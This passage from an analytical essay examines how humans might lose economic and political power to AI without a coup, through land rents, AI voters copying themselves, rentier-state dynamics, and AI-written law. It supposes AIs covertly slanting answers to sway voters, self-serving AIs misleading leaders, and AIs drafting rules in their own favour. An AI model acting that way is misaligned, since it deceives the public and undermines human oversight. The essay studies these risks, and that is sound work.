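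Smith also says his argument covers only limits that apply to AI and not to humans. People don't need chips, so a chip shortage protects them. But they do need energy and land, and he warns that AI's owners could bid energy prices so high that people couldn't afford fuel or even food. He thinks chips will probably remain the tighter limit. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests something other than energy makes computing expensive.

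### Working horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too, in pulling things, but their numbers fell steeply after motor vehicles arrived. Smith argues that horses needed space for stables in cities and people's time to look after them, and that their owners found more profitable uses for both. On this account, food wasn't the problem, because calories were getting cheaper.

A worker can remain useful and still cost more to keep than their work is worth. Suppose a horse did $3 of work a day and cost $2 a day to keep. If the price of its stall rose by $2 a day, the owner would lose a dollar a day on it, even though it did the same work. In the discussion titled *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one commenter made a similar argument about people. If an AI could do the same work with fewer physical resources than it takes to keep a person alive, the commenter argued, it would be more profitable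 to stop supporting the person and use the resources to run more AI.

Horses are a good comparison for human wages but a poor one for human survival. A horse owns nothing. In Sen's terms, it has no entitlements and is itself part of someone else's endowment, so its owner decides whether it eats. Nobody has that authority over a person, who can own shares in the company that replaced them, live on a pension, move in with a daughter or vote for a party that promises higher benefits. The comparison is closer for people who have no property, no family able to help and no government that has to listen to them.

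### When rent outruns income

Barnett's article includes a formula that makes the threat from land easier to see. Output is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where L is labour (human and AI together), K is capital, W is land, A is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to 1. Suppose land receives 10% of income, so c is 0.1, and AI makes labour and capital each a thousand times more abundant. Wages fall by half, and technology would only have to become twice as productive to undo that. But land rents rise about 500-fold, so rent rises a thousandfold relative to wages.

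A general improvement in technology doesn't fix this, because a higher A raises wages and rents by the same proportion. If the land that grows a worker's food used to cost 2% of their wage, it now costs 20 times their wage, unless farms can produce the same food on much less land. So someone who lives on wages could afford plenty of manufactured goods but not enough food.

This could also happen gradually. Say a person earns $20,000 a year, and the land that grows their food rents for $400, or 2% of their income. Their income rises by 3% a year and the rent by 10%. Rent takes up their whole income when

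0.02 × (1.10/1.03)^t = 1

which happens after about 60 years.

| Year | Income | Rent on land for food | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $400 | $19,600 |
| 20 | $36,100 | $2,700 | $33,400 |
| 40 | $65,200 | $18,100 | $47,100 |
| 50 | $87,700 | $47,000 | $40,700 |
| 60 | $117,800 | $121,800 | −$4,000 |

The money this person has left after buying food grows every year for about 40 years, then falls to zero within the next two decades. Output grows throughout. If it grows at the same 10% as rents, it is about 300 times its original size by the time this person can't afford to eat.

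The result reverses for anyone who owns the land. Someone who owns only the plot that feeds them pays no rent, and someone who owns ten such plots can rent out nine of them for about $1.1 million a year by year 60. A tenant whose income grows by 10% a year is also safe, because rent always stays at 2% of that income. Better farming would help too. If the yield per acre grew by 5% a year, rent would take about 230 years to catch up with income, and at 7% it never would.

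People can also protect themselves cheaply if they buy land early. If investors expect a 15% return, a plot that rents for $400 a year, with the rent growing by 10% a year, should cost about 400/(0.15 − 0.10), or $8,000. That is less than five months of this person's starting income. After 60 years the same plot would cost about $2.4 million.

Rents can rise this fast only if somebody else is willing to pay them. The other bidders need incomes that grow faster than the tenant's, and a use for the same land. A data centre company with human shareholders could outbid the tenant just as easily as the property-owning AIs in the farmland case. Data centres take up very little land today compared with farms, so AI would have to use far more land, perhaps for solar power, before it had much effect on food prices worldwide.

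Energy and water could become scarce sooner in particular places. Smith mentions that farm businesses use most of the water in the Colorado River, which has sometimes left nearby households short of water. He also cites the view that growing cash crops for export worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. In both cases, markets moved local resources to richer customers far away. In *The economics of transformative AI*, a talk about how AI could end the scarcity of labour, Korinek rejects the term "post-scarcity" because even cheap resources have prices.

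### Living without wages

When a commenter asked Barnett about the farmland case, he listed sources of income that could replace ordinary wages: interest, dividends, asset sales, government welfare, charity, help from relatives, and jobs such as childcare where customers prefer a human. Some of these carry a legal right to payment, while others depend on goodwill.

Dividends and interest are the most secure income because they don't depend on anyone's generosity, though they do depend on courts continuing to enforce property rights. Barnett and colleagues think that even a small amount of capital will probably pay for a comfortable retirement, because full automation would make the world so much richer. The land example partly supports this. Someone with $8,000 invested at 15% could withdraw $400 in the first year, raise that by 10% every year, and so pay the rent on the land that grows their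 food forever. But the same $8,000 in a savings account at 3% would run out in under 20 years, and people with nothing to invest would have no such income at all.

People can sell an asset only once, and how much they get depends on when they sell. Sen notes that asset markets tend to collapse during famines, so people who sell their belongings to buy food get very little for them. An AI boom might instead let landowners sell at very high prices, but they would then have to make the money last while food kept getting more expensive. Someone whose only asset was a taxi or a set of tools would be worse off, since automation might have made it worthless.

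Jobs that exist because customers prefer a human depend on those customers' tastes and on how much money they have left to spend. Bengal's barbers had such jobs, but this didn't protect them when food prices soared. If the customers are rich owners whose income grows with the economy, the work could pay very well, and Smith imagines them happily spending $300 on a haircut. But if 1% of people owned nearly everything, each of them would have to buy enough human services, such as childcare, to support 99 others. They could easily afford that much but might not want it.

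Relatives are probably the most reliable givers, but they can help only if they have something to spare, and automation could take a whole family's wages at once. Charity doesn't have that problem, because donors could be far away and enormously rich, but it can still be too little or too late. In Calcutta in 1943, relief kitchens all served meals at the same hour so that nobody could eat twice. By October the city had at least 100,000 starving and sick people, and the government decided to move them out.

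This leaves welfare, which probably matters most for people without property. Barnett and colleagues note that public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to 15–35% today. They calculate that if automation made the American economy ten times larger and tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They doubt that the rich could prevent this, because the rich haven't abolished progressive taxes or welfare so far.

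Sen's work supports them on one important point. He argued that rich countries avoid famine because social security guarantees everyone a minimum, and that high average income alone wouldn't be enough. He thought that without this guarantee, the unemployment in Britain and America when he was writing would have caused widespread starvation. He considered a country most vulnerable when many people had come to depend on wages but it had not yet built a welfare system. Many poorer countries are in that position now. They may also have few AI companies to tax, so growth elsewhere wouldn't automatically pay for benefits at home. Barnett and colleagues accept that people with almost no capital might live dreary lives and "perhaps even starve", but consider this risk quite small for citizens of high-income democracies.

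The main comparison is with Qatar, with AIs as the migrants and humans as the citizens. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, and only citizens qualify for most benefits. Citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. A similar arrangement would work for humans as long as they decide who counts as a citizen and what citizens receive. Qatar's migrants live in a very rich country and do most of its work, but they can't claim most of those benefits because they have no say in the rules.

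They also compare the end of human labour to the end of child labour. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending their children to work, and governments later banned child labour. But those children had parents who loved them and were earning more than before. Adults who lost their wages to AI would need someone else who was willing and able to support them.

Smith expects governments to step in before AI takes the energy that people need to live, because societies don't seem to let everyone starve so that a few can own everything. Modern democracies have a good record of preventing starvation, but many of the governments in Sen's history do not. In 1812 the governor of Bombay refused to move food into a part of Gujarat where a famine was developing, citing Adam Smith on leaving such matters to the market. In 1943 the authorities in Bengal focused on the total food supply and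 failed to see the famine coming. Both were colonial governments that the starving couldn't vote out. Welfare is therefore a reliable safeguard only if ordinary people keep their political power.

A cash payment also has to keep up with the price of food. Sen describes an argument Malthus made in 1800, when English parishes were giving poor families money to buy bread during a shortage. The money raised the price of grain, and Malthus thought the higher price saved lives by making other people eat less. But the higher price also meant that the next payment had to be larger. In the land example, a benefit that started at $20,000 and rose by 3% a year would fall short in the same year as the wage.

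### How low a share is too low?

A person would starve lawfully only if their wages, their property, and any help from relatives, donors and the state together weren't enough to live on. Barnett's one-in-three estimate is about wages alone, so the chance of mass starvation should be lower, perhaps much lower.

Humans as a group can afford to live if

s × Y ≥ N × c

where s is their share of total income, Y is total income, N is the number of people and c is what one person needs to survive. Suppose total income is $20,000 per person and survival costs $1,000. Humans then need at least 5% of all income. If the economy grows a hundredfold and survival still costs $1,000, they need only 0.05%. With a 1% share they would still have $20,000 each. But if the cost of survival also rose a hundredfold, to $100,000, they would still need 5%, and a 1% share would leave them far short.

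So a low human share of income is dangerous only if the necessities of life rise in price almost as fast as the economy grows. That seems unlikely for most necessities, because machines should make clothes, medicine and buildings cheaper. Land and energy are the exceptions. If they make up a tenth of the cost of survival and become a hundred times as expensive while other prices stay the same, that cost rises from $1,000 to $10,900. The average person could still afford this if humans together received 1% of all income.

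But each person receives the average only if humans divide their income equally. If a tenth of them receive 90% of it, the rest have about $2,200 a year each and can't afford to live without help. Raising their incomes to what they need to live would take about 39% of all human income. If governments could also tax what the AIs earn, it would take about 0.4% of human and AI income combined.

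## How could human votes lose their weight without a coup?

In the last example, a tax of about 0.4% on all income would have let every human afford to live. People without property can get a government to levy that tax only if it still has to respond to them. A coup could end their influence by cancelling elections or ignoring the results, but both would normally be illegal. Human votes could also lose their weight lawfully, either because AIs get the vote and outnumber humans, or because elections decide less and less while humans remain the only voters.

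### If AIs could vote

AIs cannot vote anywhere today, and the personhood bans in Idaho and Utah would probably be an obstacle in those states. But there is a reasonable moral case for letting some of them vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, a hypothetical AI with a mind much like an adult human's. Her maker does not let her vote, own property or have political opinions, which might annoy customers. The paper argues that this treatment plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents like her have a strong interest in having a say over the arrangements that affect them.

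Democratic theory gives some support for letting Emma vote. One common principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, and another is that everyone who must obey a law should have a say in it. Emma satisfies both. But companies do too, and hardly anyone thinks they should vote, so the principles also need to specify which beings count. Some people would count only beings with feelings. In John Rawls's theory of justice, a citizen needs a sense of justice and the ability to form and revise a view of what is worth pursuing, and an AI without feelings could arguably have both.

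AIs could come to outnumber human voters by copying themselves. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. If digital minds became a large majority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over benefits and the system of property rights.

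This could happen fast. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025), 174 million Americans had registered to vote in 2024 and 154 million did so. Suppose there are 170 million human voters and one million AI voters, and the number of AIs doubles every year. AIs reach equal numbers when

2^t = 170

which gives t = 7.4 years. After seven years there are 128 million AI voters, and after eight there are 256 million.

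AIs could decide elections long before that if they voted alike, as fresh copies of one mind might. If 154 million humans split 51 to 49, the winning side leads by about three million votes. After two years there would be four million AIs, enough to reverse the result if they all backed the losing side.

In the blog post *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a rich AI that makes a million duplicates of itself just in time to register for an election. It could also make them the day before a US census. That might matter even if the duplicates couldn't vote, because seats in the House of Representatives are divided among the states by population, with about 760,000 people per seat. If the census counted AIs as residents, a state full of data centres would gain seats, and each human vote in other states would have less influence over who controls the House.

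### Rules for voters who can copy themselves

Making new AIs wait before they can vote would delay the point at which they outnumber human voters, but only by the length of the wait. Schwitzgebel considers a wait of seven years, which is typical for immigrants who want citizenship, and thinks it could still produce political chaos after a few elections. He also considers letting each AI copy itself only once a year, but the AI population would still double every year, as in the example, and grow a thousandfold in a decade.

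| Rule (starting from 1 million AI voters) | Years until they match 170 million humans |
|---|---|
| AI population doubles yearly | 7.4 |
| Same, with a 7-year wait to vote | 14.4 |
| Same, with an 18-year wait | 25.4 |
| AI population grows 10% a year | 54 |
| Copies share their creator's vote | never |

The last rule comes from Shulman and Bostrom, who expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, we would change our constitutions to stop people from winning elections by paying for the most "voting-clones". We might, for example, make people share their voting power with their copies. Under this rule, after eight years of doubling, 256 million AIs would hold one million votes between them, or about 0.6% of the total. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest quotas on reproduction, or a bond that parents must post to cover what their offspring will need. They defend such rules by asking whether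 we would accept them for humans, and we surely would if people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

Splitting one vote among an AI's copies works best when the copies are exact. The rule wouldn't cover a new model that a company trained from scratch, and Schwitzgebel notes that there is no sharp line between duplication and ordinary reproduction, since a copy can come with any amount of variation. The copies also go on to live different lives, so after twenty years an AI with 1/256 of a vote could fairly complain that it has as much at stake as a human with a whole one. Schwitzgebel mentions one solution, which is to design AI persons with humanlike reproductive lives, including the burdens and delays, so that they fit existing institutions. He admits that the AIs might find this needlessly restrictive.

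A majority of copies would also have a strong interest in what governments pay out. Suppose a government pays 170 million humans $20,000 each, and eight years later 256 million AIs qualify for equal shares of the same budget. Each human and AI would then get about $8,000, which might be enough for an AI to live well but not for a human. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a basic income could survive only if governments favoured humans, limited AI reproduction, or combined the two.

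Shulman and Bostrom don't regard human and AI interests as hopelessly opposed. If the digital economy became astronomically large, they think, leaving 0.01% of resources to humans could give humans most of what they would want from having everything, while taking almost nothing from the AIs. But the deal would be hard to maintain once its beneficiaries were a small minority. They consider creating a large majority of AIs that want to uphold it. That might work better than any voting rule, but humans would then rely on the values of AIs rather than on their own votes. Shulman and Bostrom are also unsure whether it is acceptable to engineer minds to consent.

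A simpler way to avoid the problem is to give AIs property and contract rights but no vote. *AI Rights for Human Safety* supports those private rights and makes no strong prediction about political ones. It observes that resident foreigners and foreign companies can enforce contracts in countries where they can't vote, and that few governments tax them heavily enough to make those rights worthless, since that would destroy the gains from trade. So Barnett's hope that AIs will join the economy as owners doesn't require giving them the vote. The paper opposes an unsupervised right to reproduce, partly because AIs could soon outnumber humans by orders of magnitude.

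Democracies have almost never fought one another, a pattern known as the democratic peace. Goldstein suggests that war with AIs would therefore be less likely if they also lived under democratic government. AIs could become citizens of existing democracies, or humans could set up a new democratic state for them. Goldstein also thinks that AIs with some political rights in a human country might identify with that country instead of with other AIs.

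These proposals would affect human voters very differently. Citizens of a separate AI state would have no vote in Ohio, though their state might become much richer and stronger than the United States. If AIs became US citizens instead, they could outvote the humans in Ohio within a decade. Making them citizens would be an odd way to protect humans, since it would lower the risk of a violent takeover by making a lawful one easier. The historical evidence is also weak support for this proposal, because every democracy on record consisted of humans, who take about two decades to raise a new voter.

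In a democracy, human voters or their representatives would have to agree to extend the vote to AIs, and most might refuse. But politicians have often extended the franchise when they expected the new voters to support them, and a party that was popular with AIs would be tempted to do the same. Its leaders would only need to win once, because humans who later regretted the decision would have to persuade AIs to vote to give up their own franchise.

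### If only humans vote

Human votes could lose their force even if AIs are never allowed to vote. Governments listen to people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police who will turn up for work and follow orders. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need made states more responsive, for example by leading them to pay for schools and extend political rights to the people whose work and service they wanted.

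Suppose a government collects $5 in taxes on wages for every $1 it collects from companies. If half the workforce goes on strike, the government loses about 42% of its revenue, even if company profits don't fall. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the government collects $1 from wages for every $19 from companies. The same strike would cost it 2.5% of its revenue.

Soldiers and officials provide a different kind of protection, because they can refuse to shoot at a crowd or falsify a count, and leaders know this. A government that replaced them with obedient machines would usually be acting within the law and would have good reasons. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI administration to bring less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. But the people who might have refused an unlawful order would be gone, which would make a later coup easier.

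None of this takes away anyone's vote. A prime minister who expects to lose the next election still has a reason to please voters, whether or not they pay tax. So when a government depends less on its citizens, it matters most where elections are already weak or leaders are thinking about weakening them.

### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with rentier states, countries whose governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. The political scientist Michael Ross did the best-known work on how oil revenue affects democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. Ross proposed that governments with oil money can keep taxes low, so people demand less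 from them, and can spend generously on public benefits and security forces. *The Oil Curse* (2012) reported that oil-producing countries in the developing world were 50% more likely than others to have autocratic rulers.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the view that oil and mineral wealth makes countries less democratic. Comparing oil countries with others could mislead, because oil countries might be autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and several of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

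Jørgen Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit. Once governments in developing countries seized control of their oil industries, the money went to the state.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who receives the money. AI profits would free a government from relying on its people only if the government owned the AIs or taxed them heavily. If the profits stayed with companies, the government might need its people less but depend on the companies more.

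The oil evidence is also mostly about dictatorships that survive rather than established democracies that fail. This offers some reassurance to people in stable democracies, but very little to people elsewhere. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it struck oil in 1969, and it remains one. Its government saves much of the oil money in a fund and still taxes its citizens heavily.

Oil revenue, however, replaces only taxes. Oil states still have to recruit soldiers and officials, often from abroad. AI could do those jobs too, which would make a government far more independent of its people than oil ever has. Nobody can estimate how much more from oil data, because no country has yet run without human soldiers and officials.

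Citizens can lose most of their political weight without losing their income, as happened in Kuwait. Kuwaitis pay no income tax and receive generous benefits, and for most of the past six decades they have also elected a parliament. In 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

### Everyone, or everyone else?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that governments may stop caring about citizens whose labour has no value. But he thinks the people who run the leading states and AI companies would keep their power, leaving a few humans in charge. He doubts that several dozen people would compete so fiercely that they all lost control, because they would have truthful AIs to warn them, few enough rivals to negotiate with, and strong reasons to agree. He puts the chance that all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI at about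 a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

That estimate is a guess, but the distinction between losing power to AIs and losing it to a few people is a good one. If a president and ten executives make every decision, nearly everyone has lost their political weight, but to other humans rather than to AIs. The two situations may feel the same to a voter whose benefits depend on those decisions.

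The argument also assumes those few people have AIs that tell them the truth and do as they ask. If the AIs were slightly self-serving, a president might not find out until it was too late.

### Money and advice

Companies could use money from AI to influence elections and laws. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, estimated that the 2024 federal elections cost about $16 billion. If AI-run firms made profits of $10 trillion a year, they could match that spending with 0.16% of one year's profit. American law lets companies spend unlimited sums on political advertising as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate, so they wouldn't need to bribe anyone.

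Political advertising is less effective than the spending on it suggests. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on whom people vote for in a general election. Voters usually know which party they prefer, and the other side advertises too. Money probably buys more influence over obscure matters, such as how a tax code treats data centres, because few voters are watching and only lobbyists may have read the proposal. Those rules could matter a great deal if governments came to depend on taxing AI firms.

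If humans own the firms, the lobbying will mostly serve those owners. It would serve AIs if they had aims of their own and controlled the spending, which is possible in a company without human members and perhaps in one whose shareholders no longer monitor it.

AIs could also influence laws by writing them. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. The politicians would still cast the deciding votes, but they might no longer be able to tell whether a bill would do what its sponsors promised. Anyone who wanted to check would probably have to ask another AI.

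Davidson thinks this would be fine, even desirable, if the AIs were well aligned. Ministers already depend on civil servants who know far more than they do, and most voters have never read a statute. He suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests, which would let ordinary people follow legislation more closely than they can now. This is probably the most hopeful possibility in this area, but it requires AIs that work for the voter and not for the company that supplies them. It would also work less well if legislators, lobbyists and voters all relied on the same three or four models, because a mistake or bias in one of them would affect all three groups at once, and nobody would have an independent adviser to notice it.

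### How well can AI change people's minds?

People might also vote differently because an AI persuaded them to. It could do this openly, by making its case to anyone willing to talk, or covertly, by slanting its answers whenever a subject came up.

As an invented example, suppose 100 million voters use the same assistant, and it covertly favours one side of a policy debate. If a fifth of them raise the subject and the assistant persuades 2% of those, 400,000 people change their minds. If it instead asks every user to have an open conversation about the policy, and a tenth agree, persuading 10% of those would change a million people's minds.

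Different numbers could reverse the order. But covert persuasion is inherently limited, because the assistant has to wait for people to bring up the policy, and even then they may mostly want help with something else.

Open persuasion is also more clearly lawful. Secretly arguing against customers' views might break consumer protection rules, whereas openly making a case is ordinary political speech. An AI could therefore try to win votes lawfully by asking people for a conversation.

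People can change their minds about a policy and still vote for the same party, because they care more about something else or dislike the alternative. Voters in an election also hear from more than one side. If every party had an equally persuasive AI, much of the AIs' effect on votes might cancel out, as it seems to with advertising. But it wouldn't cancel out on AI policy if all the parties' AIs favoured the same one, even if the parties disagreed about most other things.

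Even a small effect could matter, though, because people may use the same assistant for decades and some elections are very close. In 2016 Donald Trump won the presidency by winning Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, each by less than one percentage point.

### Humans as pensioners

If humans keep the vote but produce almost nothing, they will be asking AI-run firms to support them indefinitely. Patel thinks this could work, and compares humans to retired people. He estimates that an American with a six-figure salary gives up about 20% of it to support the old. Few people would give strangers that much voluntarily, but workers pay because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country would be worse. AIs could pay taxes for the same reason, as long as the law let them work and didn't take nearly everything. Patel thinks this is more realistic than expecting every AI ever built to love humanity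 enough to give up its surplus. He also points out that institutions can adapt to great changes, since a government designed in the 1780s still regulates Apple.

Kulveit replied that the payments would be stable only if humans kept a great deal of influence over the state. He said that few groups, if any, seem to have kept their political power after losing all their economic power, and gave the European aristocracy as an example of a group that lost both. He was also not persuaded by the example of Apple, because labour's share of income has hardly changed in a century, so the government that regulates Apple has always needed human workers. Another critic of Patel's argument expected AIs to challenge the payments in court or try to change the system without breaking the law.

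The comparison between pensioners and humans who depend on AIs is imperfect. Workers support the old partly because they have parents and partly because they expect to be old themselves. AIs won't become human, so they would lack the second reason. Pensioners also paid in when they were young, which future generations of humans might not have done.

In one way, though, humans would be better off than pensioners. Retired people are a minority of voters and need the support of younger voters. If only humans could vote, the people receiving the money would be the entire electorate.

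Kulveit's claim about history is also a little too strong. Farming produces less than 2% of the European Union's output, yet farm support takes up about a third of the EU's budget. Farmers have lost most of their economic weight, but they haven't lost political weight in proportion. Still, they own valuable land and grow food that everyone needs, and it's hard to think of a group that lost all its economic leverage and still got its way.

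### The British aristocracy

Around 1880, a few thousand families owned most of the land in Britain and Ireland. They filled the House of Lords, which could reject almost any law, and supplied many of the country's ministers. Within about two generations they had lost most of this power.

Much of the landlords' decline was economic. Cheap grain from North America arrived in the late 1870s, and by the mid-1890s English farm rents had fallen by roughly a quarter. The rest of the decline came from laws passed by Parliament. The secret ballot of 1872 stopped landlords from checking how their tenants voted, and the reforms of 1867 and 1884 extended the vote to a majority of men. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919.

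In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that taxed land, which led to two general elections. The king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the old ones if necessary. In August 1911 the Lords voted 131 to 114 to give up their veto over money bills and their power to delay most other laws for more than about two years. A 1999 act removed all but 92 of the hereditary peers from the House.

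Nearly all of this was lawful. The main exception was Ireland, where rent strikes and violence helped push the landlords out. But even there, the government lent tenants the money to buy the land, and from 1903 it also paid landlords a 12% bonus for selling.

Patel can find encouragement here. Nobody seized the typical duke's house, and many families sold their land, bought shares and lived comfortably. The Grosvenors, who own a large part of central London, are still among the richest people in the country. Heavily indebted families that owned only farmland often did much worse, and they are easy to overlook because their houses are no longer open to visitors.

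Kulveit is right that the aristocracy lost its political power along with its economic dominance. But the economic loss can't have been the only cause, since Parliament greatly extended the vote in 1832 and 1867, before rents collapsed. Aristocrats lost control mainly because millions of other people got the vote. Their history therefore better matches a world in which AIs can vote, with humans in the aristocrats' position, than one in which only humans can.

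Humans might not stay as comfortable after losing power as the aristocrats did. Aristocrats could join a company's board or marry an American heiress, and the people who replaced them in power also owned property. A law that let Parliament confiscate a duke's shares would have worried shopkeepers with savings too. AIs that owned property might support secure property rights for the same reason, unless they could easily write a law that applied only to humans.

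Most importantly, the aristocrats who stayed rich lived on what they already owned, so they didn't need voters to approve a payment to them every year. Their example is fairly good news for humans who have substantial investments when their labour loses its value, but not for the quarter of Americans with no wealth, who would depend on the kind of transfer that Patel describes and Kulveit expects to fail.

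## Could the rules themselves be lawfully changed against humans?

Britain's aristocrats stayed rich partly because the people who replaced them in government mostly left property law unchanged. India's princes, by contrast, lost their legal protection. When they merged their states into the new country in the late 1940s, they received a constitutional promise of yearly payments, free of income tax. In 1970 the government tried to end the payments by presidential order, but the Supreme Court ruled that it couldn't. The government then won an election by a wide margin and, in 1971, amended the constitution to abolish the payments.

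Respect for property law would protect humans in the same limited way. An AI that never takes what belongs to someone else can still acquire a field if the law changes to allow it to buy the field without the owner's consent, or to tax the owner more than the field earns. AIs or their backers could get such laws passed if they gained a majority in the legislature or if legislators came to depend on them. The AIs could then acquire what humans used to own without breaking any law.

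### How a legislature can move property

A tax can work against humans even if everyone pays the same rate. In the earlier example, human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 25%. Suppose a government takes 6% of everyone's wealth each year. AI wealth still grows by 17.5% a year, but human wealth shrinks by 1.3% a year and halves in about 53 years. Humans' share of total wealth would fall even without the tax, but the tax also makes them poorer in absolute terms, unless the government spends enough of the revenue on them.

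Compulsory purchase (eminent domain in the US) lets a government take land for a public purpose if it pays for it. The owner normally gets the market price, which may be well below what the property is worth to them, and gets none of the value the new project creates. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a private redevelopment that was expected to bring jobs and tax revenue. AI-run industry could offer the prospect of tax revenue and growth on almost any site. Being made to sell early could also leave an owner much worse off. In the land example, the plot that feeds one person is worth about $8,000 at the start and $2.4 million after 60 years. An owner who had to sell at the start and kept the money in a savings account at 3% would have about $47,000 by then.

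Governments often pay nothing if they only restrict how people use their land. In 1926 the Supreme Court upheld a zoning plan in Euclid, Ohio, although a landowner complained that it had cut the value of its site from $10,000 an acre to $2,500. American courts require compensation if a rule makes land worthless, but a rule can remove much of the land's value without meeting that test. For example, a legislature could reserve a river's water for cooling data centres. Farmers downstream would keep their fields but have much less use for them, and an AI firm could then buy the fields cheaply.

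Humans could also lose power if the law starts to require more than they can do. Kolt imagines laws that require people to watch for an unfathomable number of risks. This could happen without anyone meaning to exclude humans. Under a common economic test of negligence, people should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average. Suppose a farm machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance each season of causing $100,000 of damage, so a check that removes the risk is worth up to $100. If the check takes $500 worth of a farmer's time, skipping it is reasonable. Once an AI can do it for $5, a court might expect every farmer to have it done. The farmer can comply by hiring the AI, so such a standard would first give AIs more de facto control. If the law instead required operators to be able to do the check themselves, the farmer would have to stop farming.

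Inflation takes wealth from people who hold money or are owed a fixed sum, and benefits those who owe it. At 10% a year, it halves the value of a fixed pension in just over seven years. Linking benefits to prices helps, but somebody has to choose which prices. Suppose manufactured goods make up 80% of a price index and food makes up 20%. If machines make the goods 5% cheaper while scarce land makes food 10% more expensive, the index falls by 2%. A benefit tied to that index would also fall by 2%, even though the people living on it would be paying more for food.

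Constitutions restrict some of these measures, but legislators can amend a constitution if enough of them agree. In the United States this takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The amendment that abolished slavery in 1865 shows that such a majority can lawfully cancel a whole class of property. It paid slave owners nothing, although slaves had been one of the largest forms of wealth in the country. The amendment was entirely just, so a rule change is not wrong merely because it takes property without compensation.

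### AIs as authors of the law

Kolt expects AI agents to use the law, by making contracts and bringing lawsuits, and also to draft, interpret and enforce it. Some of this has begun. In 2023 a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation, and the United Arab Emirates has said it plans to do so nationally. Some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions. AIs could also look for tax evasion or watch traffic cameras, and officials might eventually let them decide which laws to enforce and against whom.

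An AI that helps to write or enforce the rules that apply to it has a conflict of interest. Kolt's example is an AI that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations because they would make its own transactions easier. A mild version already exists in the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its AI, Claude. It lists five employees and several Claude models as authors, and in many cases the models wrote the first draft. The constitution is a company document rather than a law, and the company's staff decided what went into it. But Kolt points out that the models didn't have to scheme for the role, because humans invited them.

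Stricter enforcement could move resources away from humans without any change in the wording of a law. If a person breaks 20 minor rules a year, each with a fine of $100, and officials notice 1% of violations, the person pays an average of $20 a year. If AIs notice every violation, the same behaviour costs $2,000 a year. An AI that rarely makes mistakes would pay almost nothing. Kolt is more worried about the effect of perfect enforcement on protest, since people who wanted to challenge a bad law might be punished before they could make their case.

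He uses the term "legal disempowerment" for the risk that humans lose their agency within the legal system as AIs reshape it. AIs might change rules faster than people could learn them, or reason about them in ways people couldn't follow. He draws here on Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that the law could become incomprehensible to humans. A person can be legally disempowered in this sense and still be rich, just as most people today keep their homes without understanding the whole tax code. But people who can't follow the law are less likely to notice a harmful rule change before it takes effect.

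An AI built to respect the law for its own sake would presumably still enforce a harsh law that a legislature had properly passed. Kolt discusses this kind of respect using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between people who merely predict punishments and people who treat the law as a standard for their own conduct. An AI of the second kind might follow the spirit of a law as well as its wording, and so be less inclined to look for loopholes.

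### Enclosing the commons

Rule changes of this sort have transferred a great deal of land. In much of England before the 18th century, villagers farmed scattered strips in large open fields, and many could graze animals or gather fuel on common land. Parliament passed more than 5,200 acts between 1604 and 1914, most of them after 1750, to divide this land into separate private plots. The acts covered about 6.8 million acres, or just over a fifth of England.

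The procedure was lawful and fairly orderly. Local landowners petitioned for an act, and Parliament usually wanted the consent of people who owned at least three-quarters of the land by value. A few large owners could therefore outvote a whole village. Commissioners then surveyed the parish, cancelled the common rights and gave each recognised owner a plot in exchange. People who could prove a legal right got something, but those who had grazed a cow only by custom usually got nothing. If a right belonged to a cottage, the plot went to the landlord, not the tenant who kept the cow. Owners also had to pay fencing and legal costs, which drove some of the smaller ones to sell.

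Enclosure involved little outright fraud, though the large landowners who promoted it usually chose the commissioners, and most members of Parliament owned land. The state sometimes used force to uphold the new boundaries. In 1830 villagers at Otmoor in Oxfordshire tore down the fences, and soldiers took about 40 of them prisoner, but a crowd in Oxford freed them.

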